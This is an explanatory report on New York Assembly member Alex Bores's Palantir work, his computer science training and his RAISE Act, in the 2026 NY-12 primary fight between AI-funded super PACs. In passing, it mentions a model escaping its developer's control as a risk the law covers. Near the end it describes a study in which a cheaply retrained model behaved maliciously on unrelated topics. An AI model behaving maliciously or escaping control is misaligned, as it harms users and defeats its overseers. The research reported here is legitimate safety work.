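# Alex Bores's Palantir and computer science background in the 2026 AI super PAC fight

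## The election, the candidate and the super PACs

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who ran for the US House in 2026 and lost in the primary. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, which sells software for combining and searching large amounts of data. He later co-wrote New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Bores presented this background as his qualification to regulate AI, while Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI executives and investors, portrayed his work at Palantir as complicity in deportations.

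One of the network's early backers was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The narrator of one ad said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," referring to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. A group backed by a Palantir founder was thus paying to tell voters that a job at Palantir should count against a candidate. Wright noted the irony in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, a CNN report of February 2026, and Bores called it hypocrisy. The group had formed to oppose the kind of state AI law Bores had sponsored, and the voters in this election were Manhattan Democrats, which largely explains the choice of attack.

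### The seat and the candidates

New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) covers the middle of Manhattan, including Midtown, Central Park and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It runs from roughly 14th Street to 110th Street, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat first elected to Congress in 1992, decided not to run again in 2026, giving Midtown its first open congressional seat in decades, according to the New York politics magazine City & State (2026).

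Democrats so outnumber Republicans in NY-12 that The Jerusalem Post described the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, as "sure to win" the general election in November. Anyone who wanted to influence who took the seat therefore had to persuade Democrats by June 23.

Eight candidates ran. By April four of them led in polling, fundraising and local press attention, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*:

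- Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the West Side, had worked for Nadler, for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and for Governor Kathy Hochul. Talking Points Memo called him the "paid-his-dues Democrat" and noted that all three supported him.
- Bores represented part of the East Side in the Assembly. Carolyn Maloney, who had represented much of the East Side in Congress for three decades, backed him, as did the state AFL-CIO and several large unions.
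- Jack Schlossberg, 33, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy with a large following on social media.
- George Conway is a lawyer and former Republican who became one of Donald Trump's best-known critics.

City & State expected the race to come down to Lasher on the West Side and Bores on the East Side, despite the fame of Schlossberg and Conway. In late polling reported by The Jerusalem Post, Lasher had 22 percent and Bores 20, with Schlossberg and Conway near 10 and about a third of voters undecided. Lasher won the primary.

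Lasher also supported AI regulation. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, the official page for Bores's AI bill, lists Lasher first among the co-sponsors, and Nichols (2026) observed in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, a report for The Nation, that Lasher had put forward his own regulatory agenda. Beating Bores was therefore unlikely to win the AI industry a friendlier vote from Manhattan. Bores told Nichols that the super PAC was really trying to intimidate the rest of Congress.

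### The RAISE Act

The law at issue is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores sponsored in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes sponsored in the State Senate. It applies to "frontier models," general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, each of these companies must publish and follow a detailed plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a short list of causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from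 its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify a new state office of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's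 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The negotiations also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The law firm Davis Polk confirms that the final version of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Some reports from early 2026, including Wright's and a note by the law firm Alston & Bird, give the date as March 2026, but they predate the final amendments.

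Bores called the resulting law "the strongest AI safety law in the country." The claim is defensible, but New York's law now closely follows California's, and its lead is smaller than "strongest" suggests. According to Morrison Foerster, New York is stricter about the reporting deadline (72 hours against 15 days) and fines for repeat violations, but only California protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

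### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that can accept contributions of any size from individuals, companies and unions and spend without limit on elections. It may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, according to *Registering as a Super PAC*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the campaign finance laws. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections in *Citizens United*, and a related case, *SpeechNow*, opened the way to committees devoted solely to such spending.

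Super PACs have to report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that the reports do not necessarily reveal the money's original source. A nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can give to a super PAC without publicly naming its own donors. Both sides in the Bores fight had such a nonprofit.

Super PACs mostly make independent expenditures. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group on election spending, defines these as payments for communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign or party. The definition doesn't limit the subject of the ad, so a super PAC whose donors care about AI can run ads about immigration, and it has good reason to if immigration is what sways voters in that primary.

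Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, American Mission, did something similar in Texas, where it ran an ad before the March 2026 primary promoting House candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior." The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in the ad, only a line about investing in technology to "defeat China." American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, and Gober won the nomination. In the same season, Leading the Future's network was telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores had equipped Trump's deportation agency.

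### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered with the FEC in August 2025 and announced that it had $100 million to spend. Two political consultants run it: Zac Moffatt, who was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. They modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, a Fortune report on the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote that in 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter's unsuccessful Senate bid in California.

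The parent committee raises money and passes it on. It had made no independent expenditures by June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It sent $5 million to each of two affiliates in December 2025 and again in February 2026. American Mission supports Republicans, while Think Big works in Democratic races and paid for the ads against Bores. Each received another $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on the issue alongside them and does not have to name its donors.

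A few people supplied nearly all of the disclosed money. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for 2025, records $50.1 million in contributions. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and was attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. In February 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million, which raised the parent committee's total to $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* page. Campaign Legal Center has given a higher figure of over $125 million, but its donor list includes $50 million from the two founders and another $50 million from their firm. The committee's filing for 2025 treats gifts from the firm and its founders as the same money.

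Lonsdale's disclosed share is small. His company, Lonsdale Enterprises, gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican affiliate. Another investor, Ron Conway, gave $500,000 to Think Big, according to the news site NOTUS. Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, therefore helped fund the network, but the filings show no payment from him to the committee that attacked Bores. Palantir's current executives were not among the donors, and CNN had to correct Wright's story on this point.

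The companies that made the ads are harder to identify. In a May 2026 complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center said that 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending had gone to one company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, which listed a mail center as its address and had no website. Nearly all of American Mission's spending had gone to a second company, formed on the same day. Campaign Legal Center alleges that both companies are shells that hide the real vendors, which would break disclosure law.

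The network justifies its spending by arguing that states should not regulate AI separately. When the group launched, Moffatt and Vlasto warned of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation." SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that the group does support "sensible guardrails" that keep the United States ahead of China. Jesse Hunt, a strategist for the network, told Wright that fractured regulation threatens American competitiveness. The industry wants a single federal standard that would override state laws.

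The New York and California laws give that argument some support. A company that sells one model in both states will have to report the same accident to two offices by two different deadlines. But Hochul's amendments brought the laws close enough that they require identical safety plans, and Morrison Foerster expected the change to ease the burden of complying with both, so the patchwork that Bores helped to make is mild so far. The argument is stronger as a forecast, since other states may not copy California as New York did. It is also unclear what would replace the state laws, because Congress had passed no federal standard when the ads against Bores began. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected.

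### Public First Action

The main organization on the other side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit whose leaders include former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. It too works through party-specific super PACs. Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats and backed Bores.

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models and a direct competitor of OpenAI, announced a $20 million gift to the group. Anthropic (2026) argued that AI was improving faster than policy could follow, that there were "no official guardrails in place," and that most of the political money had gone to people who opposed any. Public First Action's priorities, as the company listed them, were:

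- transparency about the most powerful models;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks;
- a federal framework for AI.

The last item means that both camps want a national standard. They disagree about what should happen to state laws such as RAISE in the meantime. Public First Action would let Congress override them only if it enacted stronger safeguards. Carson also appeals to the industry, telling Wright that a hands-off approach would produce a public backlash and that his group was "saving AI from itself." In a Gallup survey that Wright cites, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, which gives Carson's argument some support.

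An AI company that pays for a campaign about AI rules has an interest in the outcome, whichever rules it prefers. Anthropic says the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers. Nichols favors regulation but wrote that he did not want OpenAI, Palantir or Anthropic telling Americans how to regulate AI.

Public First Action also discloses less about its donors than Leading the Future does, because it raises money through a nonprofit, while Leading the Future raises most of its money through a super PAC. In April 2026, Anthropic was Public First Action's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*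 (2026) reported a week after the primary. Most of that money came from donors the public cannot identify.

It is less clear that Anthropic's money helped Bores than much of the coverage implied. When Anthropic announced a second $20 million gift in July 2026, it said both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026). The February announcement had not mentioned that limit. If the group kept to it, Anthropic's money did not pay for ads, though a gift that covers a nonprofit's policy work can free other donors' money for elections. The $25 million on the other side came from Brockman and his wife, not from OpenAI, so Talking Points Memo's summary of the race as Anthropic for Bores and OpenAI against him needs a similar qualification.

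Public First Action's Democratic arm entered the NY-12 race in February 2026 with $450,000 in support of Bores. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the other side had by then spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking him.

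## Bores's work at Palantir, 2014 to 2019

Bores started at Palantir in November 2014 as a data scientist. By the time he left in March 2019, he was one of a handful of people in charge of its federal government work, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*. East Side Feed's *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, an article from his first Assembly campaign in 2022, gives his title for his last two years there as "U.S. government lead," with a focus on strategic partnerships. That title sounds broader than the job he described in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), a New York Times podcast episode, where he said he worked on the "federal civilian side," which excludes the military and the intelligence agencies.

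The press has reported Bores's job titles and employment dates at Palantir, and a patent with his name on it is public. Almost everything else known about his work there comes from him or his campaign.

Bores joined Palantir at 24 from a consulting firm that prepared economic evidence for trials. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was then recruiting with a pitch that appealed to a young Democrat. As Bores recalled it, fascism grows when governments fail their citizens, so software that helped government keep people safe while protecting their privacy would help prevent it. Karp supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, while another co-founder, Peter Thiel, backed Donald Trump. By May 2026, Bores was telling a panel of local journalists, The New York Editorial Board (2026), that the company's leaders had sided with "a fascist regime" (*Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign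 for Congress*).

### What Palantir's software did

Palantir's business was data integration. A large agency usually keeps its information in separate systems that different contractors built at different times. One system may list a person by name, another by account number and a third only by address. Integration means matching these records so that an investigator can search them all at once.

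Palantir's *Back-End Application Overview*, a help page from January 2017, lists the main parts of the system. Customers model their data as "objects," such as people, payments or documents, and import records from many sources into that model, which the company calls an ontology. Federated search queries several databases at once. The software tracks changes and lets administrators control in detail who can see what.

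Connecting a customer's systems took a lot of manual labor. Bores told Klein that engineers did this work on site and that Palantir considered it, together with the software, the real source of its value. He said the company was "aggressively anti-A.I." in those years and regarded AI as a "magic layer" that other firms advertised on top of the hard part. This view had some merit, since a program can't analyze records until someone has put them into a form it can use.

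When Klein asked Bores how much AI had entered his work at Palantir, he answered, "Not at all." The job let him claim to know how federal agencies buy and use data software, and what happens when a new administration wants to use it differently. To argue that he knew enough about AI to regulate it, he had to rely on his computer science degree and what he did after Palantir.

### The civilian projects

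Bores led Palantir's project at the Justice Department under Loretta Lynch, President Obama's last attorney general, and stayed on it under Jeff Sessions, Trump's first. The early cases concerned big banks' role in the 2008 financial crisis. According to his campaign, the department used Palantir's software to read the banks' loan tapes, data files that list each loan in a pool. These files can help show whether a bank's loans were riskier than it told the investors who bought them.

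Bores told the New York Editorial Board that this work helped to recover $20 billion for taxpayers. He did not say which settlements make up the figure. Government lawyers and investigators had to build and win those cases, so the $20 billion is a better measure of the cases' size than of Palantir's contribution or his own.

The project also targeted "pill mills," clinics and pharmacies that hand out opioids with little medical reason. By Bores's account, the department made opioids a priority for the project in early 2017. One of the achievements he cites most often therefore seems to date at least partly from the Trump administration, although he tends to introduce his Palantir work by mentioning that he joined under Obama.

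He has said less about his other projects. He worked with another contractor on tracking epidemics for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2022 he told East Side Feed that his work for the Department of Veterans Affairs got better supplies to hospitals, and in 2026 he said it helped the department staff its hospitals. Both may be true, but he gave no dates or results for either. He also said he built software to defend the government against cyberattacks after hackers compromised millions of security clearance records, including his own. He held a top secret clearance and believed he was the only candidate in NY-12 who had ever had one.

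Bores said that as part of his later job he worked with other companies to offer agencies better prices, which fits the "strategic partnerships" in his title. By the end he was helping to run a business that sold to government, as well as analyzing data.

### The 2018 patent

On August 2, 2018, Palantir applied for a patent on a system for searching very large collections of documents, naming Bores as one of 17 inventors. Patent Leaderboard's inventor page, *Alexander Bores*, lists two resulting patents, granted in December 2021 and April 2023. The second is a continuation of the first and covers the same underlying invention. Patent law does not require joint inventors to contribute equally, so the listing shows that Bores contributed to the design but not how much.

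*Multi-database document search system architecture* (Schwartz, Bores and colleagues, 2022), the published application for the second patent, illustrates the problem it addresses with a computer that can search a thousand documents a second. The computer needs more than 16 minutes to search a million documents and more than two and a half hours to search ten million. An index, which works much like the one at the back of a book, cuts the longer search to seconds, but building it takes about as long as searching everything without one. If reviewers keep adding documents and labels in the meantime, the index is out of date before it is finished.

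The inventors solve this by keeping two databases. The main one holds the documents and has an index. A second, much smaller one records changes that the index doesn't yet include. Each search uses the index for the main database, checks the small database, and combines the results. Periodically, for instance at night, the system copies the changes into the main database, rebuilds the index and empties the small database.

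The system also finds connections between documents. Suppose John Doe puts his street address in an email, and a bill in the same collection went to that address without naming him. The software can create an object for Doe, give it the address as a property, and link it to the bill. A reviewer who opens the email would then see the bill too.

The super PAC's ads called ICE's software "Bores' tech," so it matters who used this system. A campaign spokesperson told City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* that Palantir made it for the Justice Department's work on loan tapes and did not use it for ICE. The patent gives this some support, because its reviewers mark documents as "responsive," a legal term for material that falls within a demand for evidence. But its worked examples involve emails, bills, employee profiles and board minutes, and they don't mention loan tapes or name an agency.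 Palantir also filed the application more than a year after the bank work was, according to Bores, winding down. The department may have kept using the tool for other cases.

A company that owns a patent can use the patented method in any of its products. Bores told East Side Feed that none of the work he knew of combined data from different customers. His statement addresses privacy, but it doesn't rule out that Palantir reused code or designs from one customer's project in another's, as software companies routinely do. No public evidence shows that this system reached ICE, and the only support for the claim that it didn't is the campaign's word.

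### The Justice Department's request in early 2017

After Trump took office, Bores met the Justice Department's new leadership to decide what the project would work on next. The contract called for "three mutually agreed-upon case types," he told Klein, so Palantir had to accept each one. The officials first proposed the opioid epidemic, and he agreed. He also agreed to their second proposal, violent crime, provided it was not "a dog whistle." He recalled answering "We're not touching that" when they next proposed civil immigration.

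Civil immigration cases determine whether a person may stay in the country, not whether they have committed a crime. The Justice Department runs the immigration courts, so it was natural for it to make the request. The clause let Palantir decline without breaking the contract, and Bores said he had the authority to use it as project lead. He said the project did no immigration work while he was on it, but acknowledged that different decisions were made on other Palantir projects.

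Alyssa Cass, a spokesperson for his campaign, had told City & State much the same thing, saying he declined a government request to include immigration work in the scope of a Justice Department contract. Both versions come from his side, and neither was accompanied by the text of the contract or an account from a second person at the meeting. The story is specific enough to check, because it concerns a particular clause and a meeting that other people attended.

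If this account is accurate, it is the best evidence that Bores acted on his objections while he still worked at Palantir. It also shows that the company could accept contractual limits on how a government customer used its software. Bores says he and other employees wanted a similar limit in the ICE contract.

### HSI, ERO and the ICE contract

ICE chose Palantir in 2014 to build a system called Investigative Case Management, according to the Washington Examiner's *Palantir extends controversial contract with ICE* (2019). The agency had worked with the company before Bores arrived that November. Agents use the system to manage investigations and search for links between records. It runs on Gotham, Palantir's platform for investigators, and can also analyze telecommunications data, according to Washington Technology's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019).

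Palantir's customer inside ICE was Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates cross-border crimes such as drug smuggling and human trafficking. A separate division, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), finds, arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully. Early in Trump's first term, Palantir defended its contract by saying it worked with HSI and would not work with ERO.

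Bores relies on the same distinction. He told Klein that under Obama the contract covered trafficking and sometimes counterfeiting, "things that are not controversial," and that the Trump administration then tried to give ERO access for deportations. The two divisions do have different jobs, but the separation between them was never as clear as he suggests. *Human Rights Risks Briefing* (Muñoz Quick, 2019), a critical report for the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, describes a trial of Palantir's software at ICE in 2011, under Obama. The trial was supposed to target international criminal networks and terrorist organizations, but 634 of the 1,416 arrests that followed were for non-criminal immigration violations.

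HSI also raids workplaces. ICE made 1,525 workplace-related civil immigration arrests in 2018, up from 172 the year before, according to Muñoz Quick. Keeping only ERO out of the software would have left HSI free to use it in such raids. The ban Bores described to Klein, on using the software for deportations, would have had to cover both divisions to do what he wanted.

In 2017 The Intercept reported that ERO also had access to the case management system. IBTimes UK's *Palantir provides ICE with 'mission critical' software to further Trump admin deportations*, which summarized the report, put the 2014 contract at $41 million and said the system was due to be fully running by that September. The system, which the government called "mission critical", would give agents access to databases belonging to the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, among others. Muñoz Quick reports that in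 2017 ICE used it to find and arrest 443 relatives of children who had crossed the border alone.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, requested records about ICE's dealings with Palantir in August 2017 and sued for details of its government systems that December, according to EPIC's case page. Anyone at Palantir who followed news about the company could have known about the problem by the end of that year.

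Bores says that he never worked on the ICE project and never had clearance for it. He told Klein that, to the best of his understanding, Palantir was not stopping the administration from using the software for immigration. He did not think the company had built features specifically for deportations, but added, "I could be wrong about that."

*The war inside Palantir*, a Washington Post investigation (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019), reports that more than 200 employees signed a letter to Karp in 2018 about the company's work for ICE. Palantir had about 2,500 full-time employees. Employees also argued about the contracts in town hall meetings, email threads and Slack channels, according to The Daily Beast's account of the Post's reporting. This supports Bores's description of a serious internal dispute but does not show that he took part, and he did not mention signing the letter when he discussed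 the dispute with Klein. Karp publicly responded to the critics that immigration policy is a political problem and "not a software challenge."

ICE took the first public step toward renewal in May 2019, when it asked whether any other company could support the system. In the request, ICE said it assumed that "transitioning is not feasible at this time." On August 19 the government posted documents showing that Palantir would keep the work without competition for one year, with options for two more. The old contract was due to expire on September 25.

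Vice's *ICE just renewed its contract with Palantir* valued the renewal at $49.9 million. Mother Jones' *ICE Accidentally Just Revealed How Much its New Contract* explained that ICE had tried to black out the yearly amounts, but anyone could recover them by copying the text into a word processor. The first year was worth $16 million. ICE had paid an average of about $10 million a year since 2014, by Washington Technology's estimate, so Palantir had a larger contract after the controversy.

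ICE's dependence on the system might have given Palantir some leverage to demand limits on its use. An agency that believed it could not switch suppliers would have found it hard to reject a contract over a clause about deportations. No public evidence shows that Palantir sought such a clause.

The controversy in 2025 and 2026 centers on a different product, Immigration OS. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Palantir built the system for the second Trump administration and that it tracks border encounters and applications for asylum and benefits. Palantir was still calling the project a "prototype" in the spring of 2025, six years after Bores left.

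### Leaving before the renewal

Bores left in March 2019, two months before ICE's inquiry and five months before the government posted the renewal. By then, the public had been concerned about the contract for about two years. City & State noted that although he said he left over the ICE work, he "didn't leave quickly."

Bores gave his best-known explanation for leaving in a 2022 interview with East Side Feed, saying "I quit when they made the decision to renew" without the safeguards he had recommended. If "renew" refers to the August 2019 contract, he resigned before Palantir renewed it, though most people would take the quote to mean that he resigned afterward.

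Cass later told City & State, on the campaign's behalf, that Bores had thought beforehand that a renewal was likely and made plans to leave once it became clear that Palantir would let ERO use the software for deportations. Bores was more definite in April 2026, when he told Klein that executives had said to employees that they were going to renew without the guardrails, "So I made plans to quit."

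These accounts can be reconciled if "they" in the 2022 account meant Palantir's executives, who could have decided to seek a renewal well before ICE granted one. Inside the company, that decision would have been final, but the renewal was only likely because ICE still had to agree. It was also reasonable to expect a renewal, since ICE considered the system essential and the contract had a known end date.

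The weak point is the executives' decision to rule out safeguards, which no public document shows they had made, or told the staff about, before March 2019. Bores also told Klein that he had started interviewing "months and months" before he had an offer, so his job search probably began in 2018. If so, either the executives had ruled out safeguards by then, around a year before the renewal, or he began looking for other reasons or because he anticipated their answer.

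Little is documented about his own part in the internal argument, either. In 2022 he said he had objected internally and recommended safeguards. When City & State asked how he had objected to the ICE work, he described only conversations with colleagues. Someone without access to the project may not have been able to do much more, but his phrase "safeguards that I was recommending" suggests a more formal role.

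By early 2026 he had a shorter version: "I quit Palantir over its ICE contract, choosing principle." Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) included the quote and also reported a personnel complaint against him. This wording avoids the problem with the dates by leaving out the renewal, but it is still a claim about his motive. The public record supports the claims that he left during a real dispute over the contract and that Palantir later renewed it.

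Cass said the decision cost him money. She said he turned down stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement, choosing "principle over career advancement and lucrative compensation." She did not say how many options he was offered or what Palantir wanted in return. The company was still privately owned in 2019, so he could not have known what the options would be worth. He had already lined up another job when he left.

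He also stayed on good terms with at least some of the staff. Current and former Palantir employees donated to both of his Assembly campaigns and to his run for Congress. By his count, current employees gave $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on the first day of the congressional campaign, a little over 1 percent.

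## From computer science degree to AI regulation, 2013 to 2025

By his own account, Bores did no AI work at Palantir, so his claim to understand the technology depends on his education, his later jobs and his record as a legislator. He earned his first degree in 2013 from Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, where he also studied economics. The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (2025) traces his choice of school to 1998, when he was in second grade and joined his father on a picket line during a long lockout of broadcast workers.

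At Cornell, Bores won the student seat on the board of trustees and helped run a campaign against Nike over severance pay for 1,800 workers in Honduras. Nike paid $1.5 million in 2010, after Cornell and other universities canceled their contracts. His labor activism helps explain why large unions backed a former Palantir manager for Congress.

Bores specialized in machine learning for his master's in computer science, which he earned at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as Nichols noted. Machine learning, the basis of today's AI models, covers methods by which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Bores earned the degree while working. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, he listed Palantir and two start-ups and said he got the master's "during that time," so it is unclear which company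 he was working for. He had finished by March 2022, when East Side Feed called him a Georgia Tech graduate. ChatGPT came out that November, so he completed his formal training before the products he later set out to regulate reached the public.

### Adding up "nearly a decade"

Bores told Labenz that he had "worked in tech for nearly a decade" before running for office. He repeated the figure a year later in an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. His jobs before he entered politics were:

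| Dates | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2014 | Cornerstone Research | Economic consulting |
| November 2014 to March 2019 | Palantir | Data scientist, later a leader of its federal civilian business |
| 2019 to 2020 | Merlon Intelligence, which sold software for detecting money laundering | Head of the commercial division and acting general manager |
| 2020 to 2022 | Promise, which runs payment plans for utilities and governments | Head of customer success and data, later president of the transportation and tax practice |

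Bores worked in technology for seven years and four months, from his first month at Palantir to the start of his Assembly campaign in March 2022, assuming no gaps between jobs. Counting until he took office in January 2023 adds ten months. The total reaches almost nine years only if it includes Cornerstone, which was not a technology company. "Nearly a decade" is generous, and so is the "almost 5 years" he gave for Palantir, where he spent four years and four months.

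Bores began as a data scientist. Judging by his later titles, he went on to manage teams, sell software and help customers use it. He told East Side Feed that at Promise he worked with four states during the pandemic to help 50,000 people keep their heat and water on. 314 Action, a group that supports scientists running for office, calls him a "Computer Scientist" on its page *Alex Bores* and says he worked as an engineer. The Palantir patent gives the engineering claim some support. As far as the public descriptions show, none of these jobs involved building large AI models.

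### "The first Democrat"

Bores often said he was the first Democrat with a computer science degree elected at any level in New York State. He told The Cornell Daily Sun that he found this "10 percent cool and 90 percent horrifying."

Versions of the claim differ. His official New York State Assembly biography calls him the "only" such Democrat, but he told Labenz in 2025 that he was happy to say he was no longer the only one. 314 Action makes a narrower claim, that he was the first Democratic computer scientist elected to the Assembly, which could be checked against the biographies of past members. The broader claim, which covers office "at any level," may well be true, but it rests on his word because there is no obvious list of the degrees held by members of every town board and school board in the state.

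It is also uncertain whether Bores would have been the second Democrat in Congress with the degree. An undated fact sheet from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes Lieu as one of only three members of Congress who have it, but doesn't give the parties of the other two. Bores would have been the second Democrat only if both were Republicans.

Bores went further in February 2026, when he told the local news site West Side Rag that he would bring a knowledge of tech and AI that "frankly nobody else in Congress" had (Saltonstall, 2026, *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*). That claim is hard to defend. Rep. Ted Lieu had co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI with Republican Jay Obernolte, and it had produced a report with 80 recommendations (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025, *Rep. Lieu Named 2025 DC "Tech Titan"*). Bores could fairly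 say that he had passed an AI safety law, which Congress had not done.

### The 2022 Assembly race

Bores first campaigned on his degree in March 2022, when he entered the Democratic primary for an open Assembly seat on the East Side. Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He’s Tackled Tech* (2022) opened with the prospect of a Democrat with a computer science degree and reported that he had raised more than $83,000, the most of any candidate at that point. Bores told the paper that technology and government could share a "focus on results and accountability." As examples, he cited getting the Roosevelt Island tram onto Google Maps and founding a nonprofit, Foresight Partners, to train political campaigns in cybersecurity after the 2016 election.

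The Our Town profile did not mention Palantir. The same month, East Side Feed put the company in its headline, calling it a "Controversial Tech Giant," and reported that critics believed ICE had used its software to locate relatives of undocumented children. It also printed Bores's explanation that he had objected and quit. Two of his four rivals had worked on behalf of immigrants or refugees, so they had reason to criticize his work at Palantir.

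Bores won the primary anyway, and the seat that November. His work at Palantir did not disqualify him with East Side Democrats in 2022, when Joe Biden was president and no super PAC was spending millions to draw attention to it.

Bores also used the job to argue for regulation. He told East Side Feed that New York needed a digital privacy act to protect people from companies that "combine data and build large datasets." He said it should give people the right to know how a company shares their personal data and to delete that data when they leave a service. Three years later he acknowledged to Labenz that the state still had no comprehensive privacy law.

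### Drafting the RAISE Act

Some of Bores's early bills in Albany dealt with smaller technology issues. One encouraged state agencies to consider cloud computing. Another limited employment contracts that gave a company the rights to anything an employee invented, even inventions made on their own time and unrelated to the business. Bores said he copied California's rule exactly, because companies dislike following different rules in different states. He said the tech industry supported the bill even though it restricted companies.

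He tried to write the RAISE Act the same way, by consulting the companies it would cover. He told Labenz that he started from the public criticism of California's 2024 AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, and accepted perhaps 95 percent of it. He then sent a draft to five or six major AI labs and asked them to mark what they could not accept. A second draft followed around December 2024, and the bill became public in March 2025. Bores said he had adopted about 90 percent of what the industry sent him, though nobody can check either percentage without the drafts.

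His technical knowledge shows most clearly in the bill's definition of who had to comply. In the version he defended that spring, a model could count as a frontier model in two ways:

- its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million; or
- its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from another frontier model and spent at least $5 million doing so.

Distillation means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires much of the larger model's ability. The bill placed duties on "large developers," companies that had spent a total of at least $100 million training frontier models. A company could reach that total with one $100 million model or with 20 distilled models at $5 million each.

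The second route is meant to catch a company that cheaply reproduces what a rival spent heavily to build, which a rule based only on computing power would miss. Bores said he had DeepSeek in mind, a Chinese company whose inexpensive models had recently startled the industry. But he acknowledged that the clause would not have covered the model that made DeepSeek famous, because the model he believed it had learned from was below the threshold. The $100 million total was another obstacle, because Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had put the cost of one model at about $6 million. At that price, a company would need to build more than a dozen models before New York required a safety plan.

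The thresholds also left small developers a great deal of freedom. Labenz illustrated this with a project he had contributed to, in which researchers retrained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code for about $25. The model then behaved maliciously on unrelated subjects. Since distillation was so cheap and the thresholds were so high, Labenz asked what the distillation clause was for. Bores replied that without it the bill would not reach companies like DeepSeek, but that it was "really meant to just cover the frontier", particularly companies with large resources. That is a reasonable choice for a first law, since it spares start-ups and universities, but it leaves cheap modifications by small developers outside the rules.

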